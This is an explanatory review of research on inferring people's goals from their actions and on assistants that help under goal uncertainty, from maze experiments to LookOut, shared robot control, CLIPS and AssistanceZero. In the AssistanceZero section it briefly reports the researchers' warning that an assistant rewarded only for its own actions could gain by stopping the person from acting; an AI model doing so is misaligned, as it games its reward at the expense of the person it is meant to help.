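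Suppose travellers enter an airport hall and can move one square at a time left, right or straight ahead. Exit A is four squares ahead and two to the left, and exit B is four squares ahead and two to the right. The shortest route to either exit takes six steps, and both routes can begin with four steps straight ahead, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. If the airport puts a large planter directly in front of the entrance, travellers must step left for A or right for B with their first step. The worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0, and the shortest routes still take six steps.

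Keren and colleagues' method makes such changes by removing actions, as the planter does, and calculates the best set of actions to remove. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) also considers opening blocked squares. Opening a square can help if it creates a shortcut to one goal but not the other.

The worst case may be much worse than the typical one. In the hall without the planter, a traveller who picks at random between equally good moves has a 1 in 16 chance of going straight ahead four times in a row. On average, she takes about one step before turning. The planter therefore saves the observer about one step per traveller, not four, and that may not be enough to justify the inconvenience.

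The original measure also assumes that people take optimal paths. A traveller breaks that assumption by stepping left to read a sign before heading for exit B, or by stepping left to mislead the staff. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al.) extends the measure to cover both kinds of behaviour.

A designer can also use these techniques to protect the actor by keeping their goal private. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) covers changes that hide goals as well as changes that reveal them. For example, a clinic might put its entrances along a shared corridor so that people outside can't tell which service a visitor has come for.

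## Testing the models against human judgments

Most experiments test only whether an inverse-planning model infers the same goals as human observers, not whether those observers are right about the actor. Researchers show people some behaviour and compare their ratings of the possible goals with the model's probabilities. The two can match even when both are wrong. For example, a man who sees his wife filling a kettle may think she is making tea, and the model may give that goal the highest probability, when she is really descaling the kettle. To test whether observers are right, researchers also have to know what the actor wanted.

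The usual measure of agreement is the correlation between a model's probabilities and people's average ratings. This correlation can be high even when the two differ. Suppose a model gives tea a probability of 10, 50 and 90 percent in three scenes, and people's average ratings are 40, 50 and 60 percent. The correlation is a perfect 1, although people are much less sure than the model in the first and third scenes.

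Averages can also hide disagreement. If half the observers are certain that the woman wants tea and half are certain that she wants to water the plant, the average rating for tea is 50 percent, which matches an undecided model even though no observer is undecided. The choice of scenes also affects the results. When an actor walks straight to a goal, almost any sensible rule gives the same answer, so a test of such scenes produces high correlations for every model.

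### The maze experiments

Baker and colleagues told participants they would see videos of intelligent aliens moving through mazes. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 unfinished paths. For each path, they picked the most likely of three marked goals and rated the other two relative to it. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four paths by the same alien, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

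The researchers compared three inverse-planning models, which differed only in their goal priors, with a simple heuristic. The heuristic uses only the alien's last movement, treating whatever the alien moved towards as its probable goal. The table shows each model's correlation with the average ratings.

| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
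| Goals that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic came within 0.01 of the best model, because the last movement usually points to the same goal as the whole path. The heuristic's large errors all came from a few trials in which the wall had a gap. When the alien went round the wall instead of through the gap, then took a step that suited goals A and B equally well, the heuristic rated the two goals about the same. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, which makes sense if they remembered that an alien heading for B would have used the gap.

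On some of these paths, the alien then turned towards B. Participants immediately switched their judgments to B, but the fixed-goal model still gave A a higher probability because of the earlier detour. Only the changing-goal model closely matched participants' judgments both before and after the turn.

The fixed-goal and subgoal models scored low in the second experiment partly because of its design. They give the same answer for every point on a path, but people's answers changed along the path. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have encouraged people to think of goals as changing.

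The third experiment is stronger evidence against the heuristic. When an alien had passed through the same out-of-the-way square from several starting places, participants expected it to go there again, especially if the detours were long. Only the subgoal model predicted both effects, because nothing in the other models made another visit to that square likely.

No single model matched people's judgments best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people use the paths they have seen to infer both the kind of goal the actors have and the specific goal. The results fit this suggestion, because in each experiment the model that best matched people's judgments also gave the researchers' paths the highest probability.

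### Helping and hindering

Some goals are about other people's goals. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) showed 20 people videos of two characters, Large and Small, in a maze with a flower and a tree. Small wanted to reach one of the two objects. Large either wanted to reach an object too or wanted to help or hinder Small. Large could push Small around, and in half of the 24 scenarios it could also move a boulder.

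In their model, a helper's reward is Small's expected reward multiplied by a positive number, minus a penalty for the helper's own movements. For a hinderer, the number is negative. Suppose Large incurs a penalty of 3 for moving the boulder, and the move raises Small's expected reward by 2. Large's reward for the move is then 3 × 2 − 3 = 3 if it is a helper with a multiplier of 3, and −3 × 2 − 3 = −9 if it is a hinderer with a multiplier of −3. The observer must infer both characters' goals together, because pushing Small towards the tree is helpful only if Small wants the tree.

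The rival model used ten visual cues, such as Large's distance from Small, with weights fitted to the participants' answers. Each video stopped at four points, which gave 96 clips.

| Correlation with people's judgments | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Flower, tree | 0.79, 0.77 | 0.85, 0.90 |
| Helping, hindering | 0.86, 0.81 | 0.67, 0.66 |
| Telling helping from hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |

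The overall figures are close, but the cue model did better on goals that involved an object and much worse at telling helping from hindering. The same movement can serve either purpose, depending on what Small wants. The cue model also transferred badly between scenarios with and without a boulder. Its correlation with human judgments was 0.42 when its weights were fitted to the scenarios without a boulder and tested on those with one, and 0.36 in the opposite direction.

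People and the inverse-planning model sometimes disagreed early in a video. In one scenario, Small is already close to the flower when Large pushes it one step closer, then leaves for the tree. People saw this as strong evidence of helping, but it was not strong evidence under the model, because Small would probably have reached the flower anyway and Large could have saved the effort. People may give credit for help that makes little difference, and a model that assumes helpers are efficient doesn't capture this.

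### Thinking time and impossible goals

An actor's pauses and the difficulty of reaching a goal may also be evidence of what the actor's goal is. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, studied both with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. They recruited 100 people and excluded five. Participants first tried 23 puzzles, nine of which were impossible, and then judged which of two places another player was pushing a box to.

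When participants had seen no moves, and only one of the two goals was possible, they gave that goal an average probability of 59 percent. This may have reflected a preference for easy goals, since on maps with one easy goal, participants favoured it about as much whether the other goal was hard or impossible.

A simple formula for the prior closely matched these judgments. Each goal's difficulty is 5 plus the length of its shortest solution, and an impossible goal is treated as taking 26 moves, the same as the hardest achievable goal. Each goal's prior probability is inversely proportional to its difficulty. If one goal takes 5 moves and the other takes 15, their difficulties are 10 and 20, so the easier goal has a prior of 67 percent. Across 20 maps, the formula's correlation with people's average answers was 0.91. Most goal recognition models would have given each goal 50 percent.

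An informative move outweighed these expectations. On the maps designed to test moves, the average probability of the possible goal rose from 56 percent to 81 percent if the player moved towards it, and fell to 24 percent if the player moved towards the impossible goal.

Pauses had a smaller effect. On the maps with an easy goal, the probability of that goal rose from 69 to 86 percent after a quick move, but only to 75 percent after a slow one. Zhang and colleagues also expected people to take a pause as a sign that the player was choosing between two routes to the same goal, but the pause made almost no difference. The probability of the goal with only one sensible route was 58 percent after a quick move and 56 percent after a slow one.

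Participants' own playing times may explain this contrast. They had spent an average of 2.8 seconds on easy goals and 7.8 on hard ones, so a long pause is good evidence of a hard goal. They had averaged 5.9 seconds on goals with one sensible route and 6.8 on goals with two. A pause is therefore much weaker evidence of how many routes a goal has, and observers were right to give it little weight.

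Zhang and colleagues then compared several ways of calculating the likelihood. A planner that looks a limited distance ahead before each move matched people's judgments far better than Ramírez and Geffner's cost-difference method. Adding timing to the limited planner improved its match on the easy-goal maps but not overall.

Another version replaced the planner with a likelihood estimated from how the participants had played the same puzzles, and it did about as well as the limited planner. Baker and colleagues had proposed such a test in 2009 to find out whether people interpret others by running their own planning process or by applying a separate theory of how people act. The result fits the first view, but an accurate theory of how people play Sokoban would produce the same judgments.

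### Actors with bodies

The actor in a maze is a moving point, whereas a person in a kitchen has two hands and can drop things. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, published in November, built a model called GenEA that represents the actor's body and the objects around it. For each step of a plan, GenEA does the following:

1. It chooses an action, such as picking up a block with the left hand.
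2. It calculates the movement of the body and adds a small random error to where the movement ends.
3. It simulates gravity and collisions to find out what falls or topples.

The probability of a plan decreases exponentially with the kinetic energy it requires. To infer a goal, the model compares plans that include the observed action for each possible final arrangement.

Each of three experiments had 60 participants after exclusions. In the first, people saw someone's hands on some blocks and judged which of two arrangements the person was building, or saw the result and judged which of two actions came first. GenEA's correlation with the average answers was 0.88. In the second, people judged whether someone had used one hand or two to rearrange some blocks, and the correlation was 0.93. In the third, people rated how difficult it would be to cross a row of platforms, and the correlation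 was 0.91.

GenEA matched people better than simple heuristics did, such as counting the blocks still to be moved, and better than the same planner without the physics simulation. In one problem, a black block leans on a yellow one and will drop into its final position once the yellow block is removed. People and GenEA both slightly favoured starting with one hand. When the researchers tilted the black block further, so that it would no longer right itself, people and GenEA both strongly favoured using two. They also both rated wooden platforms as harder to cross than heavier stone ones, while the planner without physics made no distinction.

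The third kind of rival was a vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, which received the images and a description of the task. It also matched people's judgments less well than GenEA did, but GPT-5 was an old model by November 2026, so this result is weak evidence about what vision-language models can now do.

People also answered faster when GenEA favoured one option more strongly, with correlations of −0.54 and −0.59 in the two block experiments. In the second experiment, the planner without physics predicted response times equally well. Only part of the first experiment asked about goals, so the other results support the model's account of how people imagine plans more than its account of how they infer goals.

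### Actions within a relationship

Two colleagues who bite from the same burrito have done something more surprising than a couple who do so. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, treat this awkwardness as a cost, like distance in a maze. Leaving out the weights on each term, the utility of an action is

utility = value of the outcome − effort − risk × (1 − I)^γ

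where risk is how far the action exposes the two people to each other, and I is the intimacy of their relationship, from 0 for the most formal to 1 for the most intimate. The number γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort.

Suppose two people can share a burrito or leave. The burrito has a utility of 4 if they want it a lot and 1 if they want it a little. Sharing is uncomfortable for colleagues, which subtracts 3, but not for a couple. Leaving has a utility of zero. The table shows the probability that they want the burrito a lot, for an observer who starts at 50 percent and uses the softmax rule with β = 1.

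| Relationship | They share | They leave |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | 86% | 23% |
| Couple | 57% | 6% |

People's desires are easier to infer from sharing if they are colleagues, because they had to overcome some discomfort to do it. If they are a couple, leaving is more informative, because only a lack of interest would have stopped them from sharing.

Chen and colleagues found this pattern in six experiments with 1,554 people, who read short everyday stories and rated what they believed before and after learning what the characters did. In some experiments they knew the characters' relationship and inferred the desire, and in others they did the reverse. Biting from the same burrito suggested intimacy, but less so if the characters were very hungry or had no knife within reach. Two experiments replaced food with other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a blanket or revealing a salary.

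The model's correlations with participants' average changes in belief were 0.991 and 0.987 for the two sets of food experiments and 0.988 for the rest. The researchers estimated that variation between participants limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.997. A version without the discomfort term gave almost the same answer whatever the relationship. A version with only the discomfort term could infer intimacy from sharing, but ignored hunger and the missing knife.

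### Objections to the evidence

Mazes may be too simple to show how people understand one another. The two 2026 studies partly address this concern by using blocks, obstacle courses and stories about burritos, which are closer to ordinary life. But inverse planning does not always perform well in more realistic settings. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) tested cases in which many different plans lead to one goal. As the tasks became more complex, full inverse planning matched people's inferences less well. A version biased towards predictable plans matched them better, and its fit did not decline with complexity, perhaps because observers can't fully work out what would be rational in a complicated situation.

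Researchers also tell participants which goals to consider, so participants don't have to come up with possible goals themselves, which may be the hardest part of the task. When people could guess any English word that an actor might be spelling, exact inference matched their guesses much less closely than people matched one another. Chen and colleagues relaxed part of this restriction by using a language model, rather than a person, to list the two to four other actions that the characters might have taken. The researchers still chose what participants would rate, such as desire or intimacy.

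Another worry is that the models' settings were fitted to the data, and a flexible model can match almost any data. In the maze experiments, the best value of β for the winning model was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. β represents how careful the observer thinks the aliens are, so it shouldn't vary tenfold without a reason. Baker and colleagues suggest that it varied because the instructions for the second experiment made the aliens sound less predictable and the paths in the third were less erratic. They also scored each model on data they had not used to fit it, and found that a wide range of settings gave nearly the same correlations.

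Chen and colleagues went further by predicting each story from a model fitted to the other 15. Weights fitted only to the food stories predicted the other stories almost as well (a correlation of 0.977) as weights fitted to those other stories (0.988). But after examining the model's errors, they added a rule that gives some alternative actions more weight. The reported correlations include this rule, so they aren't a pure test of a model fixed in advance.

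Averaging makes all these correlations higher than they would be for individuals. In one of the relationship experiments, each data point combines about 320 ratings, from roughly 20 people for each of 16 stories. Even when the correlation between such averages is 0.99, the model can still make large errors about a particular reader or story. Averages are still useful for predicting a typical observer, because they cancel out careless answers.

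Excluding participants can have a similar effect. Shah and colleagues excluded 23 of the 83 people in their first experiment for answering repeated problems inconsistently, a rule they had set beforehand. In the second, they excluded anyone who didn't give a clear "one hand" answer to the three problems in which only one block moved, so agreement with the model on those problems was almost guaranteed.

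The success of simple heuristics is harder to dismiss. In the first maze experiment, a heuristic based on the actor's last movement predicted people's ratings almost perfectly, and in Ullman and colleagues' study, visual cues predicted judgments about flower and tree goals better than inverse planning did. The main reply is that heuristics fail when the situation changes, as when someone adds a boulder or a gap in a wall, while the same planning model still applies. This is good evidence that people *can* reason about what an actor would have done in a different situation. It doesn't show that they always do, because someone who used a heuristic in easy cases and reasoned about planning only in hard ones would give much the same ratings.

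### Are observers right about the actor?

Accurate observers' confidence should roughly match how often they are right. If the husband thinks there is an 80 percent chance that his wife is making tea on each of 100 mornings, she should be making it on about 80 of them. The studies above can't test this directly because the researchers designed the paths and wrote the stories, so there was usually no actor with a goal of their own.

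In *Mirroring*, Vered (2018) had three people each draw six shapes by hand, from a triangle to an octagon. Twenty observers then saw each drawing one edge at a time and guessed the shape after every edge. The goal of each drawing was known, so Vered could score each guess as right or wrong.

A program did the same task. It used a drawing planner to complete the visible edges into each possible shape, then ranked the shapes by how closely the visible angles matched the ideal ones. Except on triangles, both the observers and this program did better than a version of the program that ruled out impossible shapes and guessed among the rest.

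The program made some confident early mistakes. After two edges of a seven-sided shape, it never ranked the right answer first. The corners of a regular seven-sided shape measure about 129 degrees, compared with 120 for a hexagon and 135 for an octagon, so a corner drawn four or five degrees off is enough to suggest the wrong shape. The human observers were sometimes right at this stage, but the program could overtake them once more edges were visible. The test shows that people can guess a goal correctly well before an action is complete, but drawing differs from most behaviour because the finished shape reveals the goal.

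Zhang and colleagues' Sokoban data allow a rougher check. On the maps designed to test moves, 88 percent of participants' own choices matched the goal the researchers linked to each move. If this figure holds for both goals, an observer who starts by considering the goals equally likely should give the indicated goal a probability of 88 percent. Participants also favoured that goal but were a little less confident, giving it 81 percent when it was possible and 76 percent when it was impossible.

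Even a careful observer will sometimes infer the wrong goal. In *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer* (2018), a computer-controlled actor trained to fetch a pear first moved towards some apples, and a simulated observer concluded that it probably wanted an apple. Actors' movements were often misleading when they couldn't yet see their target and had to search for it. A model that predicts human judgments well should reproduce such errors whenever people make them, but one built to find the actor's goal should avoid them if it can.

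## Deciding how to help while the goal is uncertain

An observer who only wants to know someone's goal can pick the most probable one, but an assistant who acts on that guess also has to consider what happens if it is wrong. Suppose a toddler walks towards a stove where a toy sits beside a hot pan. He probably wants the toy, but his father should stop him even if there is only a 10 percent chance that he wants the pan.

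The most probable goal can also suggest the wrong kind of help. Suppose a woman has filled the kettle, and her husband thinks there is a 45 percent chance that she wants tea, 30 percent a hot-water bottle and 25 percent instant noodles. If he fetches a tea bag, there is a 55 percent chance that it won't help, whereas switching the kettle on helps with all three goals.

### When to act, ask or wait

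Suppose she wants either tea or a hot-water bottle, and her husband can get one of them ready. The right help gains her 5 points and the wrong help loses her 8. Asking costs 1 point and always reveals the goal, and waiting gains nothing. If p is the probability of tea, helping with tea is worth on average

5p − 8(1 − p) = 13p − 8

Helping without asking is better than waiting when p is above 8/13, or about 0.62. If he asks first, he can always give the right help, so asking is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Helping without asking is better than asking first only when p is above 12/13, or about 0.92.

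| Probability of tea | Help with tea | Ask | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | −0.85 | 4 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.10 | 4 | 0 |
| 95% | 4.35 | 4 | 0 |

At 55 percent, tea is the most probable goal, but acting on it does more harm than good. His choice also depends on how much a question would disrupt her. If she is on the phone and an interruption loses 4 points instead of 1, he should help without asking once p is above 0.69.

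Waiting is never the best choice here, because she is sure to want one of two kinds of help. But people often want no help at all. Let p now be the probability that she wants help with tea, and suppose she otherwise wants to be left alone. Asking is then worth 4 with probability p and −1 otherwise, or 5p − 1 on average. He should wait if p is below 0.2, ask if it is between 0.2 and 0.875, and help straight away if it is above 0.875.

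*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes this three-way choice for LookOut, a program that read users' email in Microsoft Outlook and offered to put meetings in their calendars. A text classifier, trained on about 500 messages that called for scheduling and 500 that didn't, estimated the probability that the user would want the calendar. Depending on that probability, LookOut waited, asked the user or opened the calendar. Users could set the value of each outcome or choose the two probability thresholds directly.

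The threshold between acting and doing nothing is L / (L + G), where L is the loss from unwanted help and G is the gain from wanted help. Both depend on the circumstances. With L = 8 and G = 5, the threshold is 0.62. If the user is concentrating on something else, L might rise to 15, which raises the threshold to 0.75. If the user is instead in a hurry, G might rise to 12 while L stays at 8, which lowers the threshold to 0.40.

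LookOut also limited the harm from wrong guesses. When it couldn't find a date in a message, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing a day. It waited longer before offering help with long messages, because Horvitz had found that people spend more time on these before turning to the calendar.

### From spreadsheets to a general model

Horvitz had worked on a similar problem since 1993 in Microsoft's Lumière project, which inferred what kind of help a spreadsheet user needed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes experiments in which a human expert played the part of the help system, watching the user's screen from another room and typing advice. Even experts were usually unsure what the user was trying to do. They learned to offer advice in small steps and to make it conditional ("if you are trying to do x,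 then..."), which let the user ignore advice based on a wrong guess.

The team's prototype for Excel used a Bayesian network covering about 40 problems. Its evidence included searching through menus, pausing and undoing an action. The program separately estimated the probability that the user wanted help at all. When this probability passed a threshold the user had chosen, a small window opened with suggestions. If the user ignored the window, it displayed an apology and closed.

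Microsoft used parts of this work in the Office Assistant of Office 97, best known as an animated paper clip. The Office Assistant covered thousands of goals, but it used only a few recent actions and did not account for the user's skill level. It also left out the threshold and showed its inferences only when the user asked for help, so its reception is not evidence about how well the threshold rule works.

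*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) formalises the problem such assistants face as a *hidden-goal Markov decision process*, a Markov decision process in which the assistant can see everything except the person's goal. The person chooses a goal at the start, then the two take turns acting, though the assistant may choose to do nothing. The assistant tries to maximise the person's expected total reward.

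Finding the best policy for the assistant is at least as hard as the logic puzzles in Blokpoel's proof, even if every action has a fixed outcome. But the proof uses unusual cases, in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. The problem is easier if the assistant only offers actions that the person can ignore without losing anything. A simple rule is then to offer whatever is most likely to be useful now. With eight equally likely goals, an assistant that follows this rule misses at most three more chances to help, on average, than one that knows the goal. It misses so few because each time the person does something other than what was offered, her action rules out goals that held at least half of the remaining probability.

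For other cases, Fern and colleagues calculate the value of each action for every goal and average these values, weighted by the goals' probabilities. They tested this on 12 graduate students in two computer games. In one, the assistant opened doors for a player walking through a grid to fetch wood, food or gold. The players needed 51 to 55 percent fewer actions than a perfect player working alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 percent, and knowing the goal would have saved 78 percent. In the other game, players cooked one of eight recipes and needed 54 or 64 percent fewer actions, depending on the version of the assistant.

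Fern and colleagues also applied the method to an assistant that predicts which folder someone wants when opening or saving a file. Using records of 810 real requests, they simulated a user who accepts useful suggestions. The simulated user needed an average of 1.23 clicks, compared with 1.37 for an earlier program and about 2.6 for the Windows default. Unlike the earlier program, their assistant suggested new folders whenever the user ignored the first suggestions. This change on its own reduced the earlier program's average to 1.34 clicks. Their assistant also considered every folder instead of only those linked to past use, which on its own reduced the average to 1.32.

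### Sharing control of a robot arm

Steering a robot arm with joysticks is slow because the joysticks control fewer kinds of movement than the arm can make. In *shared control*, a program infers what the person is reaching for and adds movements to help. Many earlier programs picked the most probable object and gave more help as confidence in that prediction grew, an approach called "predict-then-blend".

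Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, averaged over all the objects instead:

Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, a, u)

Here b(g) is the probability of goal g, x is the arm's position and u is the person's joystick input. Q_g is the cost of making movement a now and then moving towards g in the best way, including a penalty for departing from the person's command. The robot chooses the movement with the lowest average cost.

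Suppose a canteen is 45 degrees to the left of straight ahead, and a cup is equally far away, 45 degrees to the right. If both are equally likely to be the goal and the person isn't touching the joystick, the robot moves straight ahead, because that brings it closer to both. If the probability of the canteen rises to 80 percent, the best direction is about 31 degrees to the left. The robot can therefore help before it knows the goal. If the robot's hand is directly between the two objects, no movement helps with both, and the robot has to wait for more input.

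A helper using this method never acts just to gather information. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) explains that the method amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will disappear at the next step. In the kitchen example, a husband who assumed this would value a moment's wait at nearly 5 points, because he would expect to know the goal after it and give the right help. Asking is worth only 4 points, so he would never ask, even if his wife did nothing for the next ten minutes.

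Javdani and colleagues argue that this assumption is acceptable in shared control, where the person keeps providing input and would probably find questions annoying. It also makes the calculation fast enough to control a moving robot arm. It works less well in a kitchen, where someone may do nothing that reveals their goal for several minutes.

Ten people with experience in robotics used both systems to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the averaging method and used the joysticks less, and both differences were statistically significant. But they tended to prefer the older predict-then-blend system. Their mean rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer predict-then-blend) to 7 (strongly prefer averaging). With so few participants, this preference wasn't statistically significant.

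They felt more in control with the older system, and one person disliked feeling that the new system had a mind of its own. Some of those who preferred the new system let the robot do most of the work, while those who preferred the old one often pushed against the new system's movements. An assistant that minimises time and effort may neglect something people value, such as deciding for themselves how the arm moves.

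### Using instructions and actions together

People often tell an assistant what they want, but rarely in full. Suppose a husband thinks his wife is equally likely to want tea, a hot-water bottle or warm milk. She fills the kettle and says, "Could you get me a mug?" The probability of filling the kettle is 0.6 if she wants tea or a hot-water bottle and 0.05 if she wants milk. The probability of asking for a mug is 0.3 if she wants tea or milk and 0.01 if she wants a hot-water bottle.

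| Evidence used | Tea | Hot-water bottle | Warm milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her action | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| Her words | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| Both | 90% | 3% | 7% |

Neither piece of evidence makes tea more probable than both of the alternatives, but together they leave little doubt.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, an assistant that chooses how to help while it is still uncertain about a person's goal. CLIPS assumes that the person makes a joint plan for both of them, does her own part and mentions a few of the planned actions aloud. For each possible goal, a planner works out the joint plan, and the softmax rule gives the probability of her actions. A language model estimates how likely she would be to use those words if she had that plan. CLIPS multiplies these probabilities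 to update the probability of each goal, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

In one maze, a player asks for "the red key" when there are three. CLIPS infers from her movements that she wants the yellow gem and picks up the red key she needs to get it. In another maze, she asks for a red door to be unlocked when there are two. CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem, which helps her whichever of the two she wants.

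The researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only words or only actions, with an assistant that took instructions literally, and with OpenAI's GPT-4V. The table gives results for 30 maze problems. The last column shows how long it took to reach the goal with each method, relative to CLIPS.

| Method | Probability of the true goal | Share of the right helping actions chosen | Plan length |
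|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 83% | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 40% | 1.68 |
| Literal instructions, done efficiently | – | 54% | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 37% | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 85% | – |

CLIPS's estimates of the goal also had a correlation of 0.93 with the average judgments of 100 people, and its estimates of how to help had a correlation of 0.96. In 25 simulated household tasks, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 using words alone and 0.25 using actions alone.

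Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the problems to include ambiguous and incomplete instructions, so the results don't show how often an assistant would need this ability. GPT-4V is also an old model, and it saw only the final frame of each animation. The plan lengths come from a simulated partner who followed the joint plan, and a real person might not. CLIPS chooses actions by averaging over goals, much as Javdani and colleagues' robot does, so it can't decide to ask a question either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that planning over its future beliefs could let it do so.

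### Helping around the house

In the Watch-and-Help challenge, an assistant watches one complete demonstration of a household task, such as setting a table, and then helps a simulated person do the same task in a different apartment. According to *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), a neural network infers the goal from the demonstration, and a planner then chooses how to help. This setup avoids the hardest part of real assistance, which is having to act before seeing the whole task.

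Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, removed the demonstration, so that the assistant has to infer the goal while helping. Their method works as follows:

1. A neural network compares the starting state with the current one and proposes several goals.
2. A planner predicts what the person would do next for each goal.
3. When the person acts, the program discards every prediction that doesn't include the action.
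4. When no predictions are left, or they have run out of steps, the network proposes new goals.

The program chooses how to help by looking for a subgoal that would save time under many of the remaining predictions. Suppose someone has picked up two forks. Every prediction includes two plates, but half of them put the plates on the dining table and half on the coffee table. Handing her the plates would save 5 steps whichever table she wants. Putting them on the dining table would save 7 steps half the time, or 3.5 on average. The robot therefore hands her the plates. The program also subtracts a penalty for the robot's own effort and for disturbing the apartment.

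Puig and colleagues report that their assistant did significantly better than all the alternatives they tested, whether a planner or a human player controlled the person it was helping. But unlike a robot in a real home, the assistant could see the whole apartment and was tested on the same five types of task it was trained on, such as setting a table and getting snacks.

### Ten to the power of 400 goals

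Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested an assistant that had to consider far more possible goals. In their version of the building game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each of about 1,000 positions can hold one of ten types of block, including air, so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. They treat this as an *assistance game*, in which the person and the assistant share the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. A correct change to the building earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so if we ignore later effects, the assistant should place a block when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

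Because 10⁴⁰⁰ goals are too many to score one by one, AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the block at each position from everything that has happened so far. The same network predicts the person's next action, and a search program uses both predictions to plan ahead. The assistant can sometimes help while knowing little about the goal. For example, once the person has marked the outline of the house, it can dig out the foundation.

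Standard reinforcement learning did badly at this task. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could then gain by stopping the person from acting.

They also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants based on common ways of training language models. One predicts what the person will do next and does it when confident, like a code-completion tool. The other also learns to imitate a human assistant. The table shows results with a simulated builder.

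| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the builder placed or broke |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the builder | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitates a human assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two blocks of a wall that was too high, it removed the rest of the excess. Mistakes are easy to undo in this game, so an assistant can guess more often than it safely could when managing someone's bank account.

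The study also compared different models of the person for training the assistant. Models that built houses nearly optimally, including one based on noisily rational choice, predicted real players' actions much less accurately than models that imitated people, and also produced the worst assistants. Combining imitation with planning worked best, although the imitation data came from only 18 games by five people. An assistant that relies on the softmax rule alone may therefore help simulated people more than real ones.

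Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training computer assistants in the same way. For coding, the hidden goal could be a set of tests the finished program has to pass, including some the user can't see. The assistant would then have a reason to ask about ambiguous requests and to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed. This would address the weakness Ruan and colleagues found in coding assistants, which rarely noticed when an instruction was incomplete or incorrect.

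### Looking before helping

An assistant can also get more information by moving to where it can see better. Suppose a robot in the next room assigns a 70 percent probability to the woman wanting tea and 30 percent to her wanting a hot-water bottle. With the earlier gains and losses, helping with tea now is worth 1.1 points. From the doorway, the robot could see whether she opens the mug cupboard, which she does 80 percent of the time if she wants tea and 20 percent if she wants the bottle.

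If she opens the cupboard, the probability that she wants tea rises to 90 percent, and helping with tea is worth 3.74 points. If she doesn't, the probability that she wants the bottle is 63 percent, and helping with that is worth 0.21. She opens the cupboard 62 percent of the time, so looking first is worth 2.4 points on average. The robot should go to the doorway if it would lose less than 1.3 points from the trip and the delay.

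*Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) studied observers who have to make this choice while doing tasks of their own. In its preliminary experiments, the best policy divided the observer's time between gathering information and completing those tasks. Shvo and McIlraith later developed a method that uses landmarks to rule out goals. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) replaces this elimination with probabilities, so that an observer with a limited view can weigh how much each action would reduce its uncertainty.

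People make similar choices, as the players in Ying and colleagues' treasure-hunt games did when they decided how long to watch before searching.

### How help goes wrong

An assistant's help can change the behaviour it is using as evidence. In the Lumière experiments, users took bad advice seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts saw this as confirming their guess and gave more of the same advice. A robot can make this mistake more directly, by treating its own movement as evidence of the person's goal. In the earlier example with two cups, a hand that has moved 30 cm to the right gives the right-hand cup a probability of 86 percent, but the person has provided no evidence if the robot made that movement on its own.

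Javdani and colleagues count only the person's joystick inputs as evidence of the goal, and CLIPS excludes the assistant's own actions. Otherwise, an assistant that had been standing still could treat its own inaction as evidence that the person didn't need help. The drawback is that the program has to record every input and can't just compare the start and current positions.

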